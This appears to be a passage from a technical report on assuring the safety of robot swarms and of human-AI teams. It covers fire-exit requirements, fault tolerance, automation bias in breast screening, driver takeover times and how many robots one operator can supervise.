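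Hawkins and colleagues say such limits can come from comparison with an existing system, from existing standards, and from the views of people who know the setting. A developer of the cloakroom system could count how often visitors bump into staff in an ordinary cloakroom. Abeywickrama and colleagues instead considered the hazards, the available measurements and what was realistic given the system's specification, and a safety engineer reviewed the results.

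Some of the numbers clearly come from the hardware. Each robot must weigh less than 3 kilograms and carry less than 2. *DOTS* (Jones, Milner and colleagues, 2022) describes the robots that the researchers had in their laboratory, which weigh 3 kilograms and can lift 2. Taken literally, the weight limit narrowly excludes these robots. Limits like these describe what the robots can do, which may not be what visitors should accept.

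A limit based on injury would start with the force or energy of an impact. A fully loaded robot has 10 joules of kinetic energy at its top speed of 2 metres per second, and about 0.16 joules at 0.25 metres per second. The developer would then need medical evidence about how much impact a child's ankle can withstand.

Other limits would be hard to apply at a real event. A limit of fewer than 10 encounters in 1,000 seconds allows about 32 an hour. If returning a coat counts as one encounter, the last of 50 visitors would wait about an hour and a half, and the last of 10,000 almost 13 days. The robots could avoid this by leaving each coat on a counter and withdrawing before its owner steps up, but then the counter is part of the safety case. The speed limit is also restrictive in a small room. Abeywickrama and colleagues checked the requirements in a simulated copy of a laboratory 4 metres square.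 If a visitor stands in the middle, even the corners are less than 3 metres away, so every robot has to slow to an eighth of its top speed.

The limit on extra collisions is the hardest to test. If the swarm averages one high-speed collision every ten days, an increase of 0.1 percent would add one collision in about 27 years. The basic limit of one collision a day is more practical to test. If collisions occur independently at a steady rate, three days without any would give 95 percent confidence that the average is below one a day.

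### Robots at the fire exit

AERoS names blocking an important route as a hazard, but none of its example requirements mentions an exit. A robot that circles in front of a fire door all evening meets the 10 percent limit because it never stands still. Abeywickrama and colleagues add a direct requirement in their later study, *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, and check it in several ways.

Five robots have 200 seconds to find three carriers, the platforms that hold the coats, and take them to a deposit area along one wall. They search by moving at random. The room is 3.7 metres square. A red zone of 85 by 185 centimetres protects the fire exit, and no robot may enter it. An amber zone 50 centimetres wide surrounds the red zone and may contain at most one robot.

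| Level | What it represents | How much evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Formal model | The swarm as a whole, with data from the two simulations | About 55 properties, each checked on every path through the model |
| Simple simulation | Simplified carriers and perfect recognition of objects | 1,000 runs, or 2.3 days |
| Detailed simulation | Friction, gravity and noise, with the same control code as the real robots | 10 runs, or 33 minutes |
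| Real robots | The laboratory robots, tracked by cameras | 5 runs, or 17 minutes |

The simulations, the formal model and the real robots all showed that the swarm violates the requirement. In the model based on the simple simulation, a model checker found a robot in the red zone at the eleventh time step.

Robots spent less time in the red and amber zones in the detailed simulation than in reality. A robot was in the red zone for an average of 46 seconds out of 200 in simulation and 73 seconds in reality. The amber zone contained a single robot for 31 seconds in simulation and 80 in reality, and more than one robot for 11 seconds in simulation and 44 in reality. This last difference, a factor of four, was proportionally the largest, and it was in the measure that depends most on how robots affect each other.

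It is hard to tell how much of this difference is real. Abeywickrama and colleagues expected some variation because the robots move at random, and considered it infeasible to run enough physical trials to average it out. The cameras also lost sight of robots underneath carriers, once for 22.8 seconds. The simulated figures also seem inconsistent. The researchers count a robot in the red zone as also being in the amber zone, so the amber zone should be occupied for at least as long as the red zone. But 11 and 31 seconds add up to 42, which is less than 46. They may have used a different rule for these averages, in which case the simulated and real figures may not be comparable.

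The formal model adds less independent evidence than its place in the table suggests, because its data came from the simulations. If a simulation is wrong about how robots behave near walls, the model will be wrong in the same way. The data were also averaged over all the runs, which can hide a rare run in which three robots jam the exit. The real robots are a much better check on the simulations, although they share control code with the detailed simulation.

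Abeywickrama and colleagues chose their requirements to capture behaviour that nobody could predict from the robots' controllers alone. The fire exit requirement is a doubtful example. Nobody had told the robots where the exit was, so no interaction between them is needed to explain why they went there. The red zone covers about 11 percent of the floor. If five robots wandered independently and were equally likely to be anywhere, at least one would be in the zone about 46 percent of the time, or 91 seconds out of 200. The measured times are shorter, perhaps because the robots start on the far side of the room.

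That makes the violation easy to believe, and one clear violation is enough to show that a swarm breaks an absolute rule. Showing that a swarm obeys the rule takes much stronger evidence. Even if all five physical runs had gone perfectly, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the violation rate would have been 45 percent. For 1,000 perfect simulated runs, the limit is 0.3 percent, but only if the simulation is accurate.

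The researchers propose putting a Bluetooth beacon at the fire door, which the robots would avoid, and then repeating all the checks. The beacon would create a new hazard, since its battery could run out. The researchers also found that robots in the simple simulation spent more time avoiding things than searching or carrying, and might get stuck doing so. They plan to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour. During the project, the verification engineers pointed out that the first version of the simple simulation had no separate state for dropping off a carrier, and the designers added one.

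### Do spare robots help?

Winfield and Nembrini note that researchers often describe swarms as robust, usually because the group can lose a few members and carry on. The standard way to calculate this is the k-out-of-n formula. If a swarm has n robots, needs at least k of them, and each works with probability r independently of the others, the probability that enough of them work is

R = Σ C(n, i) rⁱ (1 − r)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

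Suppose the cloakroom has ten robots, needs eight to keep up with the queue, and each is 95 percent likely to last the evening. The chance that all ten last is 59.9 percent, that exactly nine last is 31.5 percent, and that exactly eight last is 7.5 percent. These add up to R, which is about 98.85 percent. Two more robots would raise R to about 99.98 percent.

If there is also a 1 percent chance that a faulty software update stops every robot at once, the chance of failure with ten robots rises from 1.15 percent to 2.1 percent. With twelve robots it is still 1.0 percent, and adding more cannot bring it below that. Winfield and Nembrini credit swarms with having no single point of failure, but they analyse random hardware faults and treat design errors, which identical robots usually share, as a separate problem.

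Swarms may also soon have more shared parts. Hauert (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Robot Swarms for Real-World Applications*, argues that robots should exchange information across the whole swarm, or nearly all of it, instead of relying only on local contact. Every robot could then learn where the fire exit is, but if the exchange depends on one network, a failure of that network could affect them all.

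In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) flew eight drones outdoors. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing everywhere it could be in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. A drone that received a box overlapping its own would brake. To force collisions, the researchers sent the drones to the same point. The system detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds in advance. However, it relies on radio messages, and many of these can also fail at the same time.

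It did so even though each drone received only about 60 percent of the messages. Phillips and colleagues calculate that at least one of five messages in a row will get through with probability 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99 percent. This again assumes independence, but interference that blocks one message may well last the two seconds needed to block the next four. The 140 successes may not be independent either. The paper also gives 140 as the number of individual drone flights, so one order to eight drones may count as eight collisions.

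Even so, this evidence is unusually direct. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 recent conference papers on swarms and groups of robots, and found that 8 percent included outdoor experiments and only 1 percent involved flying more than three drones. They also estimate that the drones' computers could handle a swarm of 3,968, but expect the radio network to become overloaded long before the swarm reaches that size.

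### Robots that only partly fail

The k-out-of-n formula treats every robot as either working or not. Winfield and Nembrini considered six kinds of fault in a swarm that moves towards a beacon and surrounds it. A robot that loses all power is almost harmless, because the others drive round it. A robot whose motors fail while its radio still works is much more harmful, because the others treat it as a member of the swarm and try to stay near it, so it holds them back.

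In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Bjerknes and Winfield measured this effect with ten small robots. Each robot turns towards the centre of the swarm if it has not had to avoid anything for 2.5 seconds. Robots that can see the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots whose view of it is blocked by others, and this difference makes the swarm drift towards the beacon. This works only with at least five robots.

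With one dead robot, the swarm took an average of 387 seconds to leave it behind, compared with the 328 seconds it would have taken if the robot had not slowed it down. When only the robot's motors had failed, the swarm took 879 seconds. With two such robots, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs.

Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated what happens in larger swarms. A swarm of N robots has a diameter proportional to √N and a speed proportional to 1/√N, so the time it needs to get away from a failed robot is proportional to N. Based on their measurements, this time is 87.9N seconds. They assumed that a robot runs for an average of eight hours before it fails, and that the swarm can tolerate the failure of 10 percent of its robots.

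A swarm of ten robots needs about 15 minutes to get away, and each robot has a 3 percent chance of failing in that time. A swarm of forty needs almost an hour, and each robot has an 11.5 percent chance of failing. On average, 4.6 of the forty fail, but the swarm can tolerate only four failures, so its reliability falls to about 0.5. If robots last 24 hours instead of eight, a swarm can have up to 70 robots instead of 20 with a reliability of 0.9.

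The exact figures are uncertain because the 10 percent tolerance comes from experiments with ten robots and the calculation assumes that every failure is of the worst kind. The calculation also applies to swarms whose robots have to work together. A cloakroom robot can carry a coat by itself, so if another robot fails, the main effect is a longer queue.

Spare robots can keep the coats moving when one breaks down, but if any one robot can block the fire exit, adding robots makes a blocked exit more likely. Suppose each robot independently has a 1 percent chance of breaking down in the red zone during an evening. The chance that at least one does so is 9.6 percent with ten robots and 63 percent with 100.

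Winfield and Nembrini combine the two effects in one formula:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

Here p₁ is the chance that a robot becomes an anchor and p₆ is the chance that it fails completely. The first term falls as the swarm grows, because a single anchor stops the swarm. The second term is the chance that every robot has failed completely, which shrinks quickly as robots are added. With p₁ at 0.001 and p₆ at 0.1, the best size is three or four robots. Winfield and Nembrini warn against taking this literally, since so few robots could not produce the behaviour they studied. But it shows why a developer should reduce p₁ before buying more robots.

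One remedy is for robots to detect and isolate a faulty neighbour. According to *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025), many existing methods treat a robot as broken if it does not answer a message in time. These methods can miss a robot whose motors have failed but whose radio still works. Intermittent faults are also difficult to detect, because the robot may have recovered by the time it is checked. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) reports that dealing early with faults that develop gradually worked as well as or better than waiting for them in almost all the cases tested. Acting early requires some warning, such as wear in a wheel bearing, and a bad software update may give none.

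### The people in the cloakroom

The cloakroom is a standard example of a swarm, but its safety depends on people throughout. AERoS requires a trained person to monitor between 5 and 20 robots. Fewer than five robots may ask that person for help at once, and only one may ask a visitor for input. If a robot gets stuck in front of the fire exit, a worker has to free it. That worker is part of the system, like the medic at the roadside, so the cloakroom is not purely a group of agents. The developer has to show that the worker will notice the robot and reach it in time.

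The limit on requests for help also depends on communication between the robots. A robot that has lost its radio link cannot detect how many others are already waiting. If the whole network fails, all 20 may stop and signal for help at once, when the worker most needs them to take turns.

Safety also depends on what visitors do. The swarm may operate only where people carry devices that let the robots locate them. This was the one safety requirement that Abeywickrama and colleagues left out of their simulation. If a visitor hands in her coat with the device still in the pocket, the robots will avoid the box where the coat is stored and fail to detect her as she walks among them.

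## What changes when an agent assists a person?

When a person shares a task with a machine, the developer has to assure the two as a pair. Suppose a program that checks X-rays misses 5 percent of fractures, and a doctor working alone misses 10 percent. If both check every X-ray and either can flag a fracture, the pair misses a fracture only when both miss it. A developer might multiply the two rates and promise that the pair will miss 0.5 percent.

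That is right only if the doctor does as well on the fractures that the program missed as on all the others. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(program misses) × P(doctor misses, given that the program missed)

If the doctor misses 60 percent of what the program missed, the pair misses 3 percent. That is lower than the miss rate of either alone, but six times the promised rate. Neither testing the program by itself nor checking the doctor's record from before she had the program can reveal the 60 percent figure.

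Often the doctor also has the final say, so she can dismiss a fracture that the program has found. If she dismisses 4 percent of its correct findings, the pair misses another 3.8 percent of all fractures, bringing the total to 6.8 percent, which is more than the program alone would have missed.

### Why people miss what the machine missed

Some fractures are hard for anyone to see, so a doctor would miss many of the fractures the program misses even if she had never used it. The other cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system recommends and disregard evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation. The program can have the same effect when it marks nothing, because the doctor may then look less carefully.

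One way to separate the two causes is to give the same people the same cases with and without the machine. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, did this with ten experienced breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The readers examined 60 sets of mammograms without AI, and again six weeks later with it. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The readers' median detection rate for these was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent when they could see that the AI had marked nothing. At those rates, if a program misses 5 percent of cancers, the program and reader together would miss about 3 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent if the reader detected as many as when working alone.

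Automation bias may not explain the whole drop. In another 14 cases, the AI flagged women who did not have cancer. Automation bias should have made the readers worse at clearing these women, but they correctly cleared 39 percent with AI and only 21 percent without it. Both changes would also occur if the readers had become more reluctant to flag cancer the second time they read the cases. A group that read the cases twice without AI would help to test this.

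Sánchez also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had prepared. Of the last 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 percent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong, while the most experienced did so 82 and 46 percent of the time. Part of each gap is the benefit of good advice, because the comparison is with right suggestions and not with no suggestions, but even the most experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions.

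It is unclear how much training helps. In a trial with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, those who received some deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial could not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. In another experiment, wrong advice misled doctors about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from a machine.

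A more direct remedy is to hide the machine's answer until the person has given hers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had selected it. This did better than conventional reading, but the two radiologists still had to read every examination.

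### Working beside a robot arm

Safety engineers use a much simpler model of the person for physical work. If a robot arm shares a floor with workers, it has to stop before anyone can walk into it while it is moving. The gap it needs is called the protective separation distance. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, which has since become part of the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots:

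S = Sh + Sr + Ss + C + Zd + Zr

In this example, the arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake evenly to a halt.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sh | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.4 s = 0.64 m |
| Sr | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
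| Ss | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 m |
| C | How far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.12 m |
| Zd | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m |
| Zr | Possible error in the robot's position | 0.01 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | 1.07 m |

More than half of the distance comes from the worker's own movement. Engineers assume a brisk walk of 1.6 metres per second if the system does not measure the worker's actual speed. If the robot moves at only 0.25 metres per second and can brake in 0.1 seconds, the distance falls to about 0.54 metres, mostly because the worker has less time to walk.

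The formula represents a person only by her speed and assumes that she is heading straight for the robot. It assumes nothing about her attention, training or intentions, so the gap it sets protects a worker who trusts the robot too much as well as it protects a nervous one. But the gap does not protect a worker who runs. At 3 metres per second, she would cover 1.2 metres while the robot stopped, and the gap would have to be 1.63 metres.

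A robot that helps someone into a coat has to touch them, so it cannot always stop a metre away. When contact is part of the job, the standards allow it within limits on the force and pressure that the robot may exert on each part of the body. Those limits prevent injuries, but they do not determine how much the robot should help. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a rehabilitation robot that has to keep a patient upright but otherwise not interfere, because the therapy depends on her own effort. If the specification required only that she never fall, the robot could meet it by carrying her.

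### Reading mammograms with AI

Advice is harder to assure than physical distance because its effect depends on what the person does with it. Some of the best evidence comes from breast screening. In Sweden and Britain, two people normally read each woman's mammograms. In 2021, Freeman, Geppert and colleagues reviewed the research for the UK National Screening Committee in *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* and concluded that AI was not specific enough to replace double reading.

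A test's sensitivity is the share of cancers it finds, and its specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears. Screening detects cancer in fewer than one woman in a hundred, so in a programme that screens a million women, a drop of one percentage point in specificity would mean recalling almost 10,000 more healthy women for further tests.

Three studies in the review by Freeman and colleagues compared 36 AI systems with the decisions that radiologists had originally made. Of these, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than two or more radiologists in consensus. Smaller laboratory studies had favoured AI, but the larger studies did not confirm their results. The review excluded studies that only calculated how a radiologist and an AI would perform together, because such calculations do not reliably predict what radiologists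 do when they have the AI. It found no study that had measured the accuracy of AI prospectively in a working screening programme.

The MASAI trial in Sweden later did so. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9 and two read those that scored 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The first row of the table comes from an earlier analysis of the same trial, which Sánchez summarises.

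| Result | With AI | Double reading without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload was also 44 percent lower with AI. Interval cancers are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's final screening. The trial's main aim was to show that AI would not increase them by more than 20 percent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its aim but did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

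The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Some of the other additional cancers might have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused symptoms, which is called overdiagnosis. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

MASAI tested a whole arrangement, including the software version, the rule about a score of 10, and Swedish radiologists. Changing any of these could change the results. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of the software, which the trial used, with version 2.1. On Norwegian data, the older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 percent. Under the Swedish rule, updating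 the software would therefore send more of these cancers to two readers. That is probably an improvement, but the trial's figures would no longer describe the system exactly.

Google's mammography software has been tested both on its own and with people able to overrule it. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* found that the software alone identified 54.1 percent of cancers, against 43.7 percent for the first human reader. (Both figures are low because they include cancers that came to light up to 39 months later.) In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) then used past cases from two NHS centres to test the same version of the software as a replacement for the second reader. When the first reader and the AI disagreed, human readers working in pairs made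 the final decision, a step called arbitration. At one centre, they also reviewed cases in which the first reader and the AI had both recommended a recall.

| Stage | Sensitivity, human and AI | Sensitivity, two humans | Specificity, human and AI | Specificity, two humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before arbitration, if either reader could recall a woman | 65.4% | 55.7% | 88.2% | 91.3% |
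| After arbitration | 49.2% | 48.0% | 96.8% | 96.5% |

Arbitration removed almost all of the AI's lead in sensitivity. It also spared many healthy women a recall, so removing it would not be an obvious improvement. The pairs of readers overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, including 80 whose cancer the original screening had also missed.

Some of their scepticism was reasonable. Warren and colleagues knew the location of the cancer in 84 women, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. The AI was right to recommend recalling these women, but a reader who checked the marked area would have found nothing there. In another 24 cases, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the readers still dismissed it.

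### Taking back the wheel

A radiologist reads easy cases along with hard ones, but the fallback driver of a level 3 car has to act only when the car cannot continue. Her average driving skill therefore matters less than her skill in those situations, right after she has been allowed to look away.

Researchers usually measure how long drivers take to respond to a request to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 70 miles per hour covers about 85 metres. Drivers took longer when they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and responded faster when the situation was urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. The effect of earlier takeovers suggests that experiments may underestimate response times on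 real motorways, where a driver may not have had a request for months.

An average also reveals little about the slowest drivers. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles per hour and asked them to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and the slowest would have travelled about 800 metres in that time. That driver might well have hurried if a lorry had been blocking the road, but a developer cannot assume so. If the car gives ten seconds' warning, the safety case also needs a claim about what the car does when nobody has responded by then, such as slowing down and stopping.

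Takeover time usually ends when the driver steers or brakes. It doesn't show that she has understood the situation, and she could swerve within two seconds into a car she hasn't seen. It also applies only when her car issues a takeover request. If her car fails to detect a stopped lorry, it issues no request, and she has to notice the lorry herself.

Developers can monitor some of these conditions instead of assuming them. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention driver-assistance systems that track where a driver is looking and suggest a break if her eyes stop moving, a sign of sleepiness in almost everyone. A car could use the same method to check that its driver is awake before relying on her.

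The driver's skill is harder to monitor, and it may fade if she rarely drives. Sánchez describes some evidence of this from medicine, in a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. After their clinics introduced AI, the share of examinations without AI in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study compared the three months before the change with the three months after it, so differences between the patients in the two periods could explain some of the fall. If the effect is real, the 10 percent that a doctor misses "alone" can change once the machine is introduced, and a developer who measured it beforehand would have to measure it again.

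### A person in ten lines of code

An engineer needs a model of the person to prove anything about how an agent and a person behave together. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a survey of methods for generating robot controllers from specifications, describes several approaches. Some researchers treat the person as an adversary who does whatever is worst for the robot. This gives the strongest guarantee, but often no controller can meet it. Others treat the person as a partner who shares control, or as someone who behaves unpredictably. Some don't model the person, and instead have the robot respond to the person's feedback or guide the person.

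Schlossman, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Achieving Formal Guarantees for Human-Aware Controllers in Human-Robot Interactions*, modelled the workload of a worker whose robot delivers and collects her work. The robot has to raise her productivity without causing the stress of a large backlog. Software generated the robot's controller from a specification in temporal logic. The guarantee holds in the model, so whether a real worker feels less stress depends on how well the model links stress to backlog.

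*A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (Webster, Western and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2020) compares a formal model with a simulation and a real robot. The robot helps a person assemble a table by handing over a table leg. It lets go only if its sensors indicate that the person is looking at the leg, has a hand on it and is pulling gently. Webster and colleagues wanted at least 95 percent of handovers to succeed in a factory, and at least 60 percent in a research laboratory.

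About ten lines of the formal model represent the person's decisions. She activates the robot, waits, says that she is ready and takes hold of the table leg. At each moment after that, she either stays on the task or loses interest. The researchers set the probability of losing interest to zero and assumed that her gaze, grip and hand position were always correct.

| Evidence, in order | Handovers that succeeded | What it revealed |
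| --- | --- | --- |
| First formal model | Almost 100% | Very little, because the robot could retry its sensors until they agreed and could never drop the leg |
| First simulation, 100 runs | 80% | The robot sometimes dropped the leg |
| Experiment, 10 people with 10 attempts each | 88% | The robot seldom dropped the leg, but its sensors often failed to detect that the person was ready |
| Adjusted simulation, 500 runs | 87.8% | The robot's software could crash |
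| Adjusted formal model | 88.0% | The figures now agreed |

The robot was therefore good enough for the laboratory but not for the factory. The comparison was useful mainly because the disagreements exposed events that the formal model had left out. For example, the researchers put the measured sensor failure rates into the model and still got a success rate of almost 100 percent. They then realised they had measured failures per handover, while the model applied the rates to each of many readings.

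The final agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had adjusted the simulation to match the experiment, and the formal model's result is just the product of four success rates, for the pressure sensor, the location sensor, the grip and the software:

0.929 × 0.969 × 0.98 × 0.998 = 0.880

The first three rates came from the experiment and the fourth from the simulation. The experiment is less precise than the agreement suggests. Even if all 100 attempts were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 80 and 93 percent.

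The formal model also attributes some human variation to the robot. Seven of the 12 failed handovers happened because the robot did not detect that the person was pulling. Webster and colleagues checked the recordings and found that these people had pulled more gently than the others. The model represents this variation as an unreliable pressure sensor and the person as perfectly reliable.

One of the most important safety requirements was that the robot must not hand over the leg before the person is ready. The experiment never tested this, because all ten people had practised and were ready every time. The formal model satisfied the requirement with certainty, but in that model the person always behaves correctly and the sensors never wrongly report that she is ready. The result is therefore little evidence that the requirement would hold with a worker who looks away to answer a question.

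Eight of the ten volunteers were roboticists or had a robotics business. Kress-Gazit and colleagues point out that there is no typical person, whereas robots of a given type are much alike, and they consider it unrealistic to verify a complete human–robot system. They still see value in a formal model because engineers must state their assumptions about people to build one, which shows where the guarantee stops and helps them design a robot that fails safely.

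Besides growing careless, like the nurse who stops waiting for the rotors, people tire during the day and gain or lose abilities over months. Abeywickrama and colleagues give the example of a mobility device for a disabled child, who needs different help as her skills develop. A model of her that was accurate when she received the device could later make it help too much. The device therefore has to update the model from sparse and noisy sensor data, and the developer has to verify the updating as well.

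Kress-Gazit and colleagues add that a robot has to judge how much to trust the person. If a wheelchair user steers towards a kerb, the chair should intervene if she is exhausted, but perhaps not if she knows the kerb is low enough to cross. A specification for this must include a measure of her ability and current state, which ordinary safety requirements do not include.

### When the pair does worse than one of its members

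*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest comparison of people, AI and human-AI pairs. It combined 106 experiments and found that pairs did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations. Losses were typical in tasks that involved choosing between options, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains.

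The result also depended on whether the person or the AI was better when working alone. If the person was better, the pair tended to outperform both, but if the AI was better, the pair tended to do worse than the AI alone. A plausible reason is that people who are better at a task can also judge more accurately when the AI is wrong.

A trial of medical diagnosis that Sánchez reviews fits this pattern. Fifty doctors worked through written cases, and those who could use the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for the others. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. Newer models are considerably stronger, but that does not by itself help the pair. Stronger models are more likely to outperform the person when each works alone, and Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in such cases.

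Sánchez suggests that a person and an agent work well together when the person can easily check the agent's advice. A radiologist can look at the area that an AI has marked, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this idea directly. Explanations from the AI may not make a diagnosis easier to check, since a persuasive one can increase a doctor's trust without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones.

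MASAI does not contradict Vaccaro and colleagues, because it compared radiologists with and without AI and had no group in which the AI decided alone. That is the right comparison for a health service deciding whether to change its current system, but it doesn't show how much the radiologists contributed.

The usual argument for keeping a person when the machine scores higher is that she can catch failures the tests did not include, but she can do this only if she can see them. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers who examined its record over 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two thirds of the cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Sánchez notes that clinicians see one alert at a time, so they cannot judge such rates.

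Some developers leave the person out. Sánchez describes a trial of an AI that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its results. The AI found 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. Those figures measure the accuracy of the results patients receive. If a clinic asked a doctor to review each result and overrule the AI when she disagreed, it would have to measure both rates again.

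## What changes when people work with many agents?

A doctor who checks a program's reading of an X-ray can give it her full attention, but someone who supervises twenty drones has to divide their attention among them, so a drone that needs help may have to wait. The developer has to show that one person can supervise that many drones and that each drone stays safe while it waits. If several people share the drones, they can also give conflicting orders.

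### How many robots can one person supervise?

Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate at once. The usual formula is

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich use neglect time (NT) as a measure of a robot's autonomy. NT is how long a robot can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (IT) is how long a person needs to correct the robot. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can help six others while it flies, so the fan-out, or the number of drones one person can operate, is 7.

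With seven drones, however, she never gets a break, because helping each one once takes 105 seconds, and by then the first needs help again. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Under that limit, she could handle only four drones, because five would keep her busy 71 percent of the time.

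Cummings and Mitchell also add the time that a robot spends waiting, WT:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 15 seconds for attention, the fan-out falls from 7 to 4. A drone may wait because the operator is helping another drone or because she has not noticed the problem. The formula suits the second case better because, when she is helping another drone, it counts the same 15 seconds twice, once as help for that drone and once as waiting for this one. Cummings and Mitchell do not intend the result as an exact prediction.

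In one experiment, 12 people each supervised four simulated military aircraft. Problems the operator hadn't noticed accounted for 63 percent of the waiting time in an easy session and 72 percent in a hard one. Including waiting time in the calculation lowered the predicted fan-out, the number of aircraft one person can supervise, by 36 to 67 percent in the hard session, depending on how the computer helped.

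One version of the software warned of busy periods and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the aircraft. This differs from automation bias because their mistake was spending too long on the advice, whether or not it was good. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Even with this version, the predicted fan-out fell by 36 percent. Only three people used each version, so some of the differences between versions may be due to the individuals.

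Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that the older formulas are too optimistic because neglect time mixes what the robot can do with how the person divides her attention. Suppose a drone can manage for 90 seconds, but the operator leaves it alone for three minutes. If an experimenter measures neglect time by watching the operator, the first formula gives a fan-out of 13, although for half of the time each drone is left alone, it has a problem that nobody is dealing with. In Perkins's model, the robot's ability sets an upper limit, and the team approaches it only if the person's attention matches that ability. Three experiments supported the model and also showed that commanding robots in groups lets one person handle more of them but makes each robot harder to observe and direct.

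The measured number of agents that one person can control varies with the task. Cummings and Mitchell cite simulations in which one person controlled between 1 and 12 aircraft, or between 1 and 8 ground vehicles. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that users in Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* study gained little from having more than about eight robots, but that some other tasks have no such plateau. The formula may be most useful for deciding what to test. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality control table for drones, used a version of it to choose fleet sizes of 5, 10 and 15 for its trials.

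### When several agents need help at once

All these formulas use averages, which hide the worst moments. Suppose each of twenty drones has a 1 percent chance of needing help in any given minute, and help takes a minute. On average the operator is busy only 20 percent of the time. But if the drones' problems are independent, the chance that two or more need help in the same minute is

1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ = 0.017

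or 1.7 percent. That is about one minute in every hour.

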